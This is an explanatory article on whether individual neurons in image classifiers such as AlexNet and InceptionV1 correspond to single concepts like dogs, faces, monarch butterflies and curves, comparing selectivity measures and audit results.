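# The search for a dog neuron: why deep networks rarely keep one neuron per concept

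## Neurons, concepts and the idea of matching them one to one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Nobody specifies what the quantities inside the network stand for, and interpretability researchers try to find out. The simplest hypothesis is that each neuron, a small unit of the network, stands for one thing that a person could name, such as an edge, a wheel or a dog. Understanding a network would then mean compiling a dictionary with one entry per neuron. Image classifiers are the natural place to try this, because anyone can check whether a photograph has a dog in it.

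### How an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Between the two lie the layers, which the network computes one after another, each from the results of the one before. A neuron is one number computed in a layer, and the value it takes on a given image is its activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe the arithmetic for InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the image network that researchers have examined most closely neuron by neuron. Each neuron multiplies the activations in the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero:

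a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the earlier activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant that training also sets. An earlier neuron excites the later one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so its convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position of the image, using a small sliding window. Each set of weights produces a grid of values called a channel, which researchers usually treat as a single neuron applied at many positions. A value's receptive field is the patch of the original image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth. If the first two layers both use 3 by 3 windows, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 by 5 in the second, and in later layers it can cover most of the image.

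Each layer takes its input from the layer before it, so what neurons detect becomes more complicated step by step. Olah and colleagues' *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) covers the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers. Most neurons in the first layer detect edges or color contrasts. The second layer has neurons that still detect an edge when its position shifts, the third has detectors for lines, corners and very small curves, and by the fifth there are detectors for boundaries, patches of fur and, crudely, small heads. The middle layers lie between these early detectors and the output categories.

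The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Most work uses the subset prepared for an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This subset has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 per category. The organizers chose the categories so that none is an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy. A beagle is a kind of dog, so a list that includes "beagle" can't also include "dog".

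In 2012 the ImageNet organizers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test how well classifiers make fine distinctions. Russakovsky and colleagues give the total as 120 breeds, but ImageNet's published class list has 118 domestic breeds (counting three sizes of poodle separately), or 121 kinds of dog with the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog. By either count, dogs make up more than a tenth of the dataset, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) questions whether that share reflects human experience or only the perspective of dog owners.

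The skew toward dogs helps the search for a dog neuron, because dog detectors are more useful to a network that must tell 118 breeds apart than to most networks. The last layer can't show whether a network forms a dog neuron on its own, since its designers gave it one neuron per category and none of those categories is "dog". If a dog neuron exists, it is in the middle layers and formed because it helped the network tell the breeds apart.

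### The naive program and where it came from

The direct way to look for a one-to-one match is to show the network many stimuli, record every neuron's activation on each one, and name each neuron after what the stimuli that activate it strongly have in common. For the 1,056 early neurons and the 50,000 validation images, this produces a table of about 53 million numbers, which a computer can handle easily.

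Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained this program to general readers in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023). His example is a dog neuron, which fires whenever the input involves a dog and at no other time, and so probably represents the concept "dog". He reports that the program fails because, although a few low-level neurons respond to basic features such as curves, deep in the middle of the network "there's nothing representing 'dog'".

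That claim needs testing, and it can mean two things. Either no neuron in the middle layers responds to dogs, or some may respond but none stands for "dog" cleanly and alone. Alexander's evidence is a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This shows that some neurons mix unrelated things. It can't support the first reading, because one neuron's responses don't show how other neurons respond, and it supports the second only if mixed neurons turn out to be typical.

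Neuroscientists were trying to match single neurons to what they respond to long before anyone tried this with deep networks. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found cells that fired for an edge at a particular angle. If later cells combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects, a cell further along might fire only for one's grandmother. Neuroscientists call this hypothetical cell a "grandmother cell". In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the human brain that seemed close to this, because they responded to quite different pictures of one particular person. But researchers can show a person only a limited number of pictures, so these recordings can't establish that a cell stays silent for everything else.

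The rival idea is a distributed code, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over several neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, trace its discussion in artificial networks back to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1986. Ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten concepts if each concept has its own neuron, but 45 if each concept has its own pair. Each neuron then belongs to nine pairs. A researcher recording from the third neuron would see it fire for nine different concepts and couldn't name it after any one of them, even though the network has a code for "dog" in, say, the third and seventh neurons together.

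A layer has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has neurons, and such directions can be read without interference from the rest. As Knauer and Rodner (2026) note in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, a network with more independent concepts than neurons therefore can't keep them all separate, which is the starting point of the theory of superposition.

### What a dog neuron would have to do

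Alexander's condition requires a dog neuron to fire for every dog and for nothing else. A neuron can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Because activations vary continuously, we say that a neuron fires on an image when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Each requirement then corresponds to a standard measure.

- Recall is the share of all dog images that lie above the threshold.
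- Precision is the share of all images above the threshold that show a dog.

A perfect dog neuron would have some threshold at which precision and recall are both 100%. A neuron that detects dog faces loses recall because it misses dogs seen from behind, and one that detects fur loses precision because it also fires for bears and coats.

An invented example shows how precision and recall trade off. The 118 domestic breeds account for 5,900 of the 50,000 validation images. Suppose a neuron exceeds a high threshold on 4,000 images, of which 3,600 show dogs. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 61%. With a lower threshold, it might fire on 8,000 images, 5,310 of them showing dogs, which would raise recall to 90% but lower precision to 66%. A neuron that fires on every image has perfect recall and a precision of 11.8%, the share of dogs in the set. That share is the baseline for judging precision.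 A neuron with 40% precision for dogs is a poor dog detector, but it still responds to dogs far more than chance would produce.

ImageNet's labels limit how precisely anyone can measure how well a neuron matches a concept. Each photograph is assigned only one of 1,000 categories, and "dogsled" is one of them. A good dog neuron should fire on most dogsled photographs because they show dogs, but a count based only on the labels would score each of those responses as an error.

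Showing that a neuron responds to nothing else is harder than showing that it responds to its concept, because any test covers only a finite list of other things. Knauer and Rodner faced this problem when they searched for grandmother cells in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Their concepts were diagnostic codes in emergency-department records. For each pair of neuron and code, they measured how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether the code is present. They then scored the pair by how rare such a strong link is among all the neurons. If a share p of neurons has a link to the code that is at least as strong, the score is −log p. A neuron's selectivity for a code is that score divided by the sum of the neuron's scores for all the codes, so a neuron linked to only one code would have a selectivity of 1.

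Most neurons were not selective for any concept. The most selective one scored 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner do not accept it as a grandmother cell. Even that score may be too high, because the measure covers only the concepts on the list, and they point out that a shorter list tends to raise selectivity.

Barez and colleagues would name a neuron after a concept only if its activation is high when the concept is present and near zero otherwise, and if changing the activation by hand also pushes the network's output toward or away from the concept. A neuron could pass the first test and fail the second if later layers don't use it. The naive program only involves observing activations, so it can't detect this failure.

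### Two ways of looking at a neuron

In practice researchers often begin with pictures before they count anything, and they have two ways of getting them.

The first is to collect top-activating examples, the few images in a dataset that activate the neuron most. This is quick and uses real photographs, but objects in photographs often appear together. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of pictures that show both a dog and a ball, where the neuron might be responding to the dog, the ball or both. Labels don't solve this problem. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* includes a fifth-layer neuron that matches the label "cat" better than any other label but, on closer study, appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

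The top-ranked images are also a very small part of the dataset. If the ten highest images out of 50,000 all show dogs, precision at that threshold is 100%, while recall is ten out of 5,900 dog images, or less than 0.2%. The images ranked lower may include thousands more dogs, or they may show cats. Looking at images from the whole range of activations helps considerably in finding out, and *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes being able to do this as a main advantage of using real images.

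The second way, feature visualization, is to make an image that activates the neuron strongly. Researchers start from random noise, calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the activation, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that would, and repeat. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so a ball that merely tends to lie near dogs should not appear. Without further constraints, the procedure mostly produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron but resembles no real object. Researchers therefore penalize fine-grained noise, shift and rotate the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive, or restrict the search to images that a second network rates as realistic. The last method gives the most photographic results, but researchers can then no longer tell which parts of the image come from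 the neuron and which from the second network.

A single optimized image can also mislead by showing only one of the things a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 whose optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images at once, with a penalty for resembling each other, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. Photographs that activate the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon similar in color and texture to dog fur. However, the penalty can also introduce details, including eyes, that have nothing to do with the neuron.

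The two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and Olah and colleagues consider the combination quite a strong argument about what a neuron detects. The optimized image shows that a pattern causes the neuron to fire, and the photographs show whether the neuron fires for that pattern in ordinary use and whether it also fires for something unrelated. Together they give good evidence on the first question about a supposed dog neuron, whether dogs activate it, and partial evidence on its precision. They give very little evidence on recall, because a dog that leaves the neuron inactive won't appear in the top photographs or the optimized image. The only way to find such dogs is to go through the labelled dog images and count the ones that don't activate the neuron.

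## Claimed face, cat and butterfly neurons, measured

Researchers have reported neurons for faces, cats and monarch butterflies, usually after looking at top-activating photographs and optimized images. For a few of these neurons, they have also counted responses over tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, enough to calculate precision and recall or at least put bounds on them. The best-documented cases come from two 2012 networks. Google researchers trained one on unlabelled video frames, and the other, AlexNet, learned from ImageNet's labels.

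### The best face neuron in a network without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) tested whether a network trained without labels could form something like a grandmother cell. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each image from its activations, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. A penalty kept most of those activations small. The network had nine layers and a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

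They then looked for a face neuron. Their test set of 37,000 images combined 13,026 faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection with 23,974 pictures drawn at random from ImageNet. For each neuron, they placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations and classified images above each threshold as faces. The neuron's score was its accuracy at the best threshold. The best neuron in the network classified 81.7% of the images correctly.

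Always answering "no face" would be right for 64.8% of the test images, since most of them aren't faces. That would produce 13,026 errors, and the neuron makes about half as many, roughly 6,770. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the neuron's errors are missed faces and how many are false alarms. Recall would be 48% and precision 100% if they were all missed faces, while recall would be 100% and precision 66% if they were all false alarms. An even split would put both at 74%. The neuron clearly carries information about faces, but it misses many faces, fires for many images without one, or both.

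Le and colleagues ran the same search for cat faces (10,000 of 28,409 images) and human bodies (13,026 of 37,000). The table compares the accuracy of the best neuron for each concept with that of the simpler alternatives. A few of the cat and body figures differ by some tenths of a point between parts of the paper.

| | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
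| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The researchers picked the best neuron using the same images that supplied its published score, so luck could have raised that score. But with 37,000 images, the luckiest of a million equally good neurons would beat the average by only about one percentage point. The untrained network is a more direct check, because its best neuron was selected the same way and reached only 67.0%. So most of the gap comes from training and very little from selection.

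The linear filters are a harder comparison. Each filter is a random patch from the training images, and its "activation" is how closely a test image resembles that patch. The best of 100,000 filters reaches 74%, which accounts for more than half of the face neuron's gain over always answering "no face". The deep network adds the remaining 7.7 points. The filters do much worse on cats and bodies, so the network adds a similar amount or slightly more for those, even though its final scores are lower.

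To test whether the neuron depended on having seen faces, Le and colleagues used a standard face detector to remove training images that contained faces, then retrained the network. The best neuron then reached 72.5%, slightly below the best template. This is good evidence that the original neuron did not just detect generic shapes that happened to suit the test. As further evidence, the 48 test images that activated the original neuron most were faces, the optimized image looked like a face, and the neuron kept responding when the researchers shifted, enlarged or turned ten faces.

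The search can't establish how the network as a whole represents faces. It would return a best neuron whether one neuron carried the concept or a hundred each carried part of it, and that neuron's score doesn't show how well the others did. The score also gives little information about what else activates the best neuron. Le and colleagues searched for the face neuron and the cat neuron separately, on different test sets, so their results don't show how the face neuron responds to cat faces. And because the faces and the other pictures came from different collections, any systematic difference in framing between the two would raise a neuron's score for reasons unrelated to faces.

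### Two scores behind the claims about object detectors

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and number. The last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels. The fully connected layers are fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 neurons each, and fc8, with 1,000 output neurons, one per ImageNet category.

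In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied two networks with this design, one trained on ImageNet and one on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each neuron, they took the 60 images that activated it most, out of about 200,000, and cut each one down to the region that activated the neuron. They showed these to online workers, who described the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit it. A neuron's precision was the share of the 60 images that fit. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last convolutional layer of the ImageNet network, the researchers counted 15 neurons out of 256 that detect dogs, plus several that detect dogs' bodies, legs and other parts.

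One strength of the method is that workers chose their own words, so a neuron could be labeled "dog" even though ImageNet has no such category. Its weakness is that workers saw only 60 images per neuron. The half of the images that came from the ImageNet competition's test set should include roughly 11,800 dogs, and 60 is about half a percent of that. Zhou and colleagues drew full precision-recall curves for some neurons, but those neurons were in the scene network, and the curves used a separate set of photographs with every object outlined.

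Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used averages instead of top images. Their class selectivity index takes the category with the highest average activation, μ_max, and compares it with the average over all the other categories, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if the neuron's average response is the same for every category, and 1 if the neuron is active for only one. They used it to test whether selective neurons matter more to a network's performance, and found no link. They also warned that the index isn't a perfect measure of the information in a neuron, because a neuron that carries a little information about every category gets a low score.

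A larger problem is that a neuron can get a high index for several categories at once. Suppose its average activation is 10 for maypoles, 9.7 for chainsaws and about 1 for everything else. The index is then 0.82 for maypoles and 0.81 for chainsaws. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) report that a real neuron in AlexNet, fc7.0, scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, yet the most common category among its top 100 images is orangutans, at 14%. Across fc7, the average index is 0.85 for each neuron's top category and 0.83 for its runner-up.

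Averages also don't show how many images produce the response. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a neuron responds to only one image, from one category, and its index is 1, the maximum. In another, a neuron responds strongly to every image but always slightly more to those of one category. Its activity could be used to identify that category without error, yet its index is 0.06.

Measures of selectivity also disagree on networks other than AlexNet. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of face selectivity on a network trained to recognize both faces and objects. When they treated each position in a channel separately, up to 20% of a layer's responses counted as face-selective under the criterion of being at least twice as strong for faces as for other things. Under the other three criteria, which were more statistical, the share never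 exceeded 3%. When they measured whole channels, one of those statistical criteria selected the most, up to 35%. A claim that some percentage of a network's neurons are selective for faces therefore means very little without the measure and the threshold.

### The audit of AlexNet

The most thorough check of these claims is by Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 neurons in conv5, fc6 and fc7. For each neuron, they computed both the earlier scores and stricter ones. They measured top-60 precision as the share of the 60 images that belonged to the most common ImageNet category among them, whereas Zhou asked people to name a theme, and this difference matters a great deal.

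Their strictest criterion is complete separation, where every image of a category activates the neuron more than any image outside it. Some threshold would then give 100% precision and 100% recall. No neuron in the three layers met this criterion for any category. Complete separation is possible in principle, since earlier researchers had found units that completely separate single letters or words in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time.

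A graded version of the criterion, recall at perfect precision, measures the share of a category's images that activate the neuron more than any image outside the category. The highest score was 8%, for neuron fc7.255 and monarch butterflies. The older scores make layer fc7 look far more selective. Of the 2,239 neurons, 14 had a top-60 precision above 90%, and 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9.

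A recall of 8% at perfect precision is less damning than it sounds, because a single odd photograph among 720,000 is enough to ruin the score. AlexNet's own output neurons do badly too. In the 2019 paper, the fc8 neurons, each trained to score one category, average about 5%, and one of the best, the goldfinch neuron, reaches 8.4%, even though the network had classified every one of these images correctly. To classify an image correctly, the network only needs the right neuron to score higher than the other neurons on that image. Recall at perfect precision instead measures how many of the goldfinch pictures score higher on the goldfinch neuron than every other picture does. A picture of another yellow bird can get a higher goldfinch score than many actual goldfinches and still be classified correctly, as long as its score for the correct bird is higher still. The network's final step, called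 softmax, turns the 1,000 scores for an image into shares of 100%, so each share depends on the other neurons' scores. After that step the average recall rises to about 80%.

So a neuron can be usable as a category detector and still fail complete separation. Earlier neurons still score much lower than output neurons, with an average below 0.25% in conv5, fc6 and fc7, at most a twentieth of the average in fc8. Some of that gap may exist because neurons before the output detect things that aren't among the 1,000 categories.

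### A monarch butterfly neuron, up close

Gale and colleagues chose neuron fc6.1199 to show what the older scores fail to measure. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are monarch butterflies. That is a precision of 98%, so the neuron counts as a monarch detector by Zhou's 75% standard. Its selectivity index is 0.92.

However, the neuron's activation on the 1,241 monarch images ranges from zero to its maximum of 95, with an average of 39. It doesn't activate at all on 72 of them, although those monarchs are as easy to recognize as the others. It also activates on about 17% of the images that aren't monarchs. If any activation above zero counts as firing, recall is 94%, but fewer than 1% of the images that make the neuron fire are monarchs.

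Gale and colleagues argue against fc6.1199 as a monarch neuron partly because the threshold for its top 60 images catches only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs, a recall of 5%. The low recall is a fault of the top-60 method. Only 60 images lie above that threshold, so even a perfect monarch neuron would catch only 60 monarchs, and the method can't distinguish a neuron that responds to every monarch from one that responds to a few dozen. The stronger evidence against fc6.1199 is that a threshold low enough to catch most monarchs also lets in a great many other images.

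### Rare categories and unselective neurons

A monarch neuron's precision depends as much on how rare monarchs are as on how often it fires for other images. Here, about one image in 581 is a monarch. A neuron that fires for 90% of monarchs and 8% of everything else would fire for 1,117 monarchs and about 57,600 other images, so only 1.9% of the images it fires for would be monarchs. On a test set in which half the images are monarchs, the same neuron with the same threshold would have a precision of 92%. To reach even 50% precision on the original images at the same recall, it could fire for only about 0.2% of the other images.

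Informedness, one of the measures in the audit, avoids this problem. It is the recall minus the share of other images that also exceed the threshold, so it doesn't change when the category becomes rarer. A neuron whose response was unrelated to the category would score 0. The invented neuron above scores 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82, the same value Gale and colleagues report for fc6.1199 at its best threshold. The highest value they found for any neuron was 0.91, again for monarchs.

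Gale and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate above 99% for the neuron with an informedness of 0.91, and they say that no neuron had a rate below 96%. In their methods section, they define the rate as the share of images from outside the category that exceed the threshold. The reported figure can't be that share, because recall is at most 1, so an informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of those images exceed the threshold. In their results, they describe the rate differently, as the share of images above the threshold that aren't monarchs, which is 100% minus the precision.

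The figures fit the description rather than the definition. At the top-60 threshold of fc6.1199, for example, they give a false-alarm rate of 0.02, which is one image out of 60. Under the definition, it would be one out of 720,295. Even on this reading, "above 99%" is slightly too high for the best neuron. If it fired for all 1,241 monarchs and the full 9% of other images, about 98% of the images above the threshold would be false alarms, and if it fired for fewer of the other images, the share would be lower. A reader who goes by the definition would conclude that the neuron fires for nearly every image, but it stays below its threshold for more than 90% of the images that aren't monarchs.

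The monarch neuron, fc6.1199, can be compared with the face neuron on the test that Le and colleagues used for faces. On a test set with 35% monarchs, a neuron with the informedness of fc6.1199 would classify at least 88% of the images correctly, compared with 81.7% for the face neuron. If the face neuron's errors are split evenly between misses and false alarms, it catches 74% of faces and also fires for 14% of other images. With faces as rare as monarchs are in the audit, fewer than 1% of the images above its threshold would be faces. This doesn't show that fc6.1199 is a fundamentally better detector, since monarchs look much more alike than faces do and the audit left out the images that AlexNet got wrong. But the face neuron's reputation as a famous success and the monarch neuron's as a cautionary example depend a lot on the proportions of the two test sets.

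Rarity explains only part of the poor selectivity. It can't explain why 72 monarchs produce no activation, or why the neuron has some activation on a sixth of all other images. Judging by these numbers, Gale and colleagues seem right that the neuron responds to some unidentified features that are more common in monarchs than in other categories.

### What people saw in the optimized images

Gale and colleagues also tested feature visualization by asking people what they saw. For each neuron, they generated 100 images that activate it strongly, using a second network to keep the images realistic, and arranged them in a grid. They showed the grids to 333 paid volunteers, five or six per grid, and asked whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common. Volunteers who answered yes then named it.

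| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, name matches the category of the top image |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The method works well for the output neurons. When people agree that they see an object, it is nearly always the one the neuron is meant to detect. In conv5, only about 11 of the 256 neurons pass the 80% mark. Zhou and colleagues found a clear theme for about 60% of neurons, but they asked a different question. Their workers could answer "blue" or "vertical lines", while Gale's volunteers were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a color, a shape or a texture, so a neuron that detected only fur would have counted as a failure.

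Conv5.183 is one of the few conv5 neurons that all the volunteers found interpretable, and they named it "dogs". The photograph that activates it most shows a flat-coated retriever, but its selectivity index is highest for the category "monitor". The volunteers may have been wrong about the neuron, or they may have been right and a score based on single categories can't detect a dog neuron.

### A perfect dog neuron, scored against breeds

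The table shows how a hypothetical neuron, with an activation of 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else, scores against the label "dog" and against a single breed, such as the flat-coated retriever. Both scores assume that all 1,000 categories have the same number of images and that 118 of the categories are dog breeds.

| Measure | Against "dog" | Against one breed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
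| Precision | 100% | 0.85% |
| Recall at perfect precision | 100% | 0% |
| Informedness | 1 | 0.88 |
| Selectivity index | 1 | 0.79 |

When the neuron is scored against any one breed, more than 99% of the images above the threshold are false alarms, because the other 117 breeds all count as errors. Its top-60 precision is also low, typically about 5% for even the most common breed. All dogs activate the neuron equally, so its top 60 images are a random sample of dogs, and that breed would supply only about three of them. Zhou's workers would have written "dog" and given the same neuron 100%. Gale and colleagues suggest that a reasonable object detector should have some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. The perfect dog neuron fails that standard for every category on ImageNet's list.

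*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of the same difficulty. The test set is two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires for the dogs and the cat. The label "dog" has perfect recall but 67% precision, "animal" has perfect precision but 50% recall, and only "pet" gets 100% on both. (The paper swaps the names precision and recall, because it treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires.) Both measures are needed because "pet" ties with "animal" on precision and with "dog" on recall.

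They turned this into a general check on 18 measures by deleting half of a concept's labels at random, or adding wrong ones, and seeing whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both versions. One is overlap, the number of images that both activate the neuron and show the concept, divided by the number that do either. Scoring a neuron only on its most activating images failed, and so did the plain difference between average activations, which is the numerator of the selectivity index. But even a good measure can only score the labels on the list. If "dog" isn't on it, the overlap for our perfect neuron is 0.85% with every breed, and no measure will return the right answer.

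The breed objection doesn't explain every neuron's low precision in the audit. ImageNet has six butterfly categories, so about one in six of the images that activate a perfect butterfly neuron would be monarchs. For fc6.1199 the figure is about one in fifty, so it responds to something much broader than butterflies. Gale and colleagues also examined three neurons in newer networks that an earlier method, Network Dissection, had ranked highest for buses. This time they considered all three of ImageNet's bus categories (school buses, minibuses and trolleybuses). Buses made up 0%, 27% and 53% of the 60 images that most activated each neuron. The neuron that scored 0%, from InceptionV1, did so even though its average activation is about three times higher for buses than for other images.

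None of these studies pooled the dog breeds and measured how selectively a neuron responded to dogs as a whole. Gale and colleagues scored conv5.183 against single categories, and Zhou and colleagues identified their 15 dog neurons from 60 images per neuron. Either result could come from a neuron that fires for most dogs and little else, or from one that fires for a few black retrievers and many computer screens.

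## Curve detectors in the early layers of an image network

The most thorough test of whether single neurons match something a person can name used curves. Ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 respond to curved lines, each at a different orientation, and a team at OpenAI spent months testing whether they actually detect curves. Curves suit such tests better than faces or butterflies because researchers can draw them at any size and angle instead of relying on labelled photographs.

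### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Google researchers built InceptionV1 in 2014, and it has about 10,000 neurons by the OpenAI team's count. Its first three layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, are ordinary convolutional layers. The next nine are mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a through mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Each of these nine runs windows of several sizes over its input in parallel and combines the results. A neuron's name gives its layer and number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 in mixed3b.

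In their 2020 survey of early vision, the OpenAI team sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, each a set of neurons in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The table lists the main kinds of detector, with counts where the researchers gave them.

| Layer | Neurons | What many of them detect |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges and color contrasts (together 85%) |
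| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of exact position, colors, coarse patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Early curves, small circles, triangles, black-and-white patches, changes from fine to coarse detail (15 neurons) |
| mixed3b | 480 | Full curves (10 neurons), object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, small heads |

The 85% figure comes from Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the survey, which also counts more than a dozen families by the fifth layer. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows the optimized images for mixed3a and every later layer. The images for mixed3a and mixed3b still look like small patches of texture because each neuron in those layers covers only a small part of the photograph.

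The weights show how some of these detectors work. A neuron in conv2d0 might fire for an edge with light on the left and dark on the right. If the two sides are swapped, its weighted sum becomes negative and its activation is zero. Another neuron in the same layer usually has the same weights with the signs reversed, so it fires for the swapped edge. A neuron in conv2d1 with positive weights from both fires for either edge. In the black-and-white detectors in mixed3a, almost all the large weights are negative and come from color detectors, so any color in the patch tends to turn them off.

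The researchers describe the families as ad hoc groupings made by people. They spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons and could not describe every neuron simply. In mixed3b, some neurons seem to be on the way to detecting a particular animal body part but still respond to many other things.

### Seven tests of a curve detector

Olah and colleagues argue that neuron 3b:379 detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, facing in one direction, and that clocks activate it because they have round rims. Many of the photographs that most activate the neuron show clocks, so a person who looked only at those photographs could easily call it a clock detector. The researchers offer seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors as a group.

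Whenever the researchers optimized images to activate a curve detector, they got curves, even when they penalized the images for resembling each other. So curves cause these neurons to fire, and if another pattern activated them about as strongly, it would probably have turned up.

The team examined photographs from the whole range of activations, including the strongest. Neuron 3b:379 activates above zero in only 11% of cases. Well-formed curves at the right orientation produce the strongest activations, and curves that are too flat or slightly turned produce weak ones. Before the network replaces negative values with zero, straight lines tend to leave the neuron's total input near zero, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees push it furthest below. To check these impressions, one researcher sorted more than 800 images, drawn in equal numbers from each band of activation, without seeing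 their activations. He labeled each image as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing the wrong way or no curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and images with strong activations nearly always contained a curve.

Strong activations are so rare that the neuron fires weakly or not at all on most of the images the labeler would call curves. Taken at face value, that means poor recall. The team chose not to draw a precision-recall curve because labeling mistakes would dominate it. In a hypothetical set of a million patches, if the neuron is silent on 890,000 and a person wrongly sees a curve in 1% of those, the neuron will appear to have missed 8,900 curves that don't exist.

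Instead, the team weighted each image by how strongly it activates the neuron, so that an activation of 400 counts four times as much as one of 100. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The other 45% comes from images that the researcher put in the other two groups, which is a lot for the best-studied neuron in the network. The team attributes this to labeling errors and noisy images. They made pictures of what the earlier neurons had contributed to the activation, and these showed that many of the supposed non-curves contained faint curves the researcher had missed. This is reasonable evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because those earlier neurons are mostly line and curve detectors and could be subject to the same error.

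Drawn curves avoid the labeling problem because the researchers know exactly what is in each image. They varied the orientation and radius, and the best drawings raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Color and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. One weakness was that changes in angle or radius that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

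In the fourth test, the researchers gradually rotated photographs that activate one curve detector. Its activation faded in a bell-shaped curve, and as it faded, the detector for the next orientation began to fire. One would expect this if the neurons detect the same shape at different orientations, but not if they detect ten different round objects.

The other three tests differ most from the naive program because they use the weights, while the naive program only observes activations. A curve detector in mixed3b receives its input from mixed3a through a 5 by 5 window, so 25 weights connect it to each earlier neuron. When the earlier neuron detects curves at the same orientation, the large positive weights trace a curve. The later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at successive points along an arc. When the earlier neuron detects the opposite orientation, the weights along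 the arc are negative. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything else makes the later neuron fire, although they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. The 25 weights are also a simplification, because the network computes this connection in two stages and the researchers multiplied the stages together, ignoring the step in between that replaces negative values with zero.

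Later neurons use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one such case in layer mixed4a. A neuron there that detects large circles has positive weights from curve detectors at all orientations, each placed where that piece of the rim would be. Another neuron uses the same detectors with the curves facing away from the center. Both sets of weights make sense if the input neurons detect curves, but would make little sense if they detected, for example, clocks.

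For the last test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, replaced the trained weights with their own. They used a short program to set about 50,000 weights across five layers, following the scheme they had found in the network, in which edges combine into lines, lines and small curves combine into larger curves, and opposite orientations inhibit each other. When they showed drawn curves to both versions, the activations of the handmade neurons roughly matched those of the trained ones over a range of radii and orientations. The handmade version was less reliable when colors and textures varied, so the scheme leaves out some of what training produced. Still, the researchers would have been very unlikely to build working neurons this way if they had misunderstood the trained ones.

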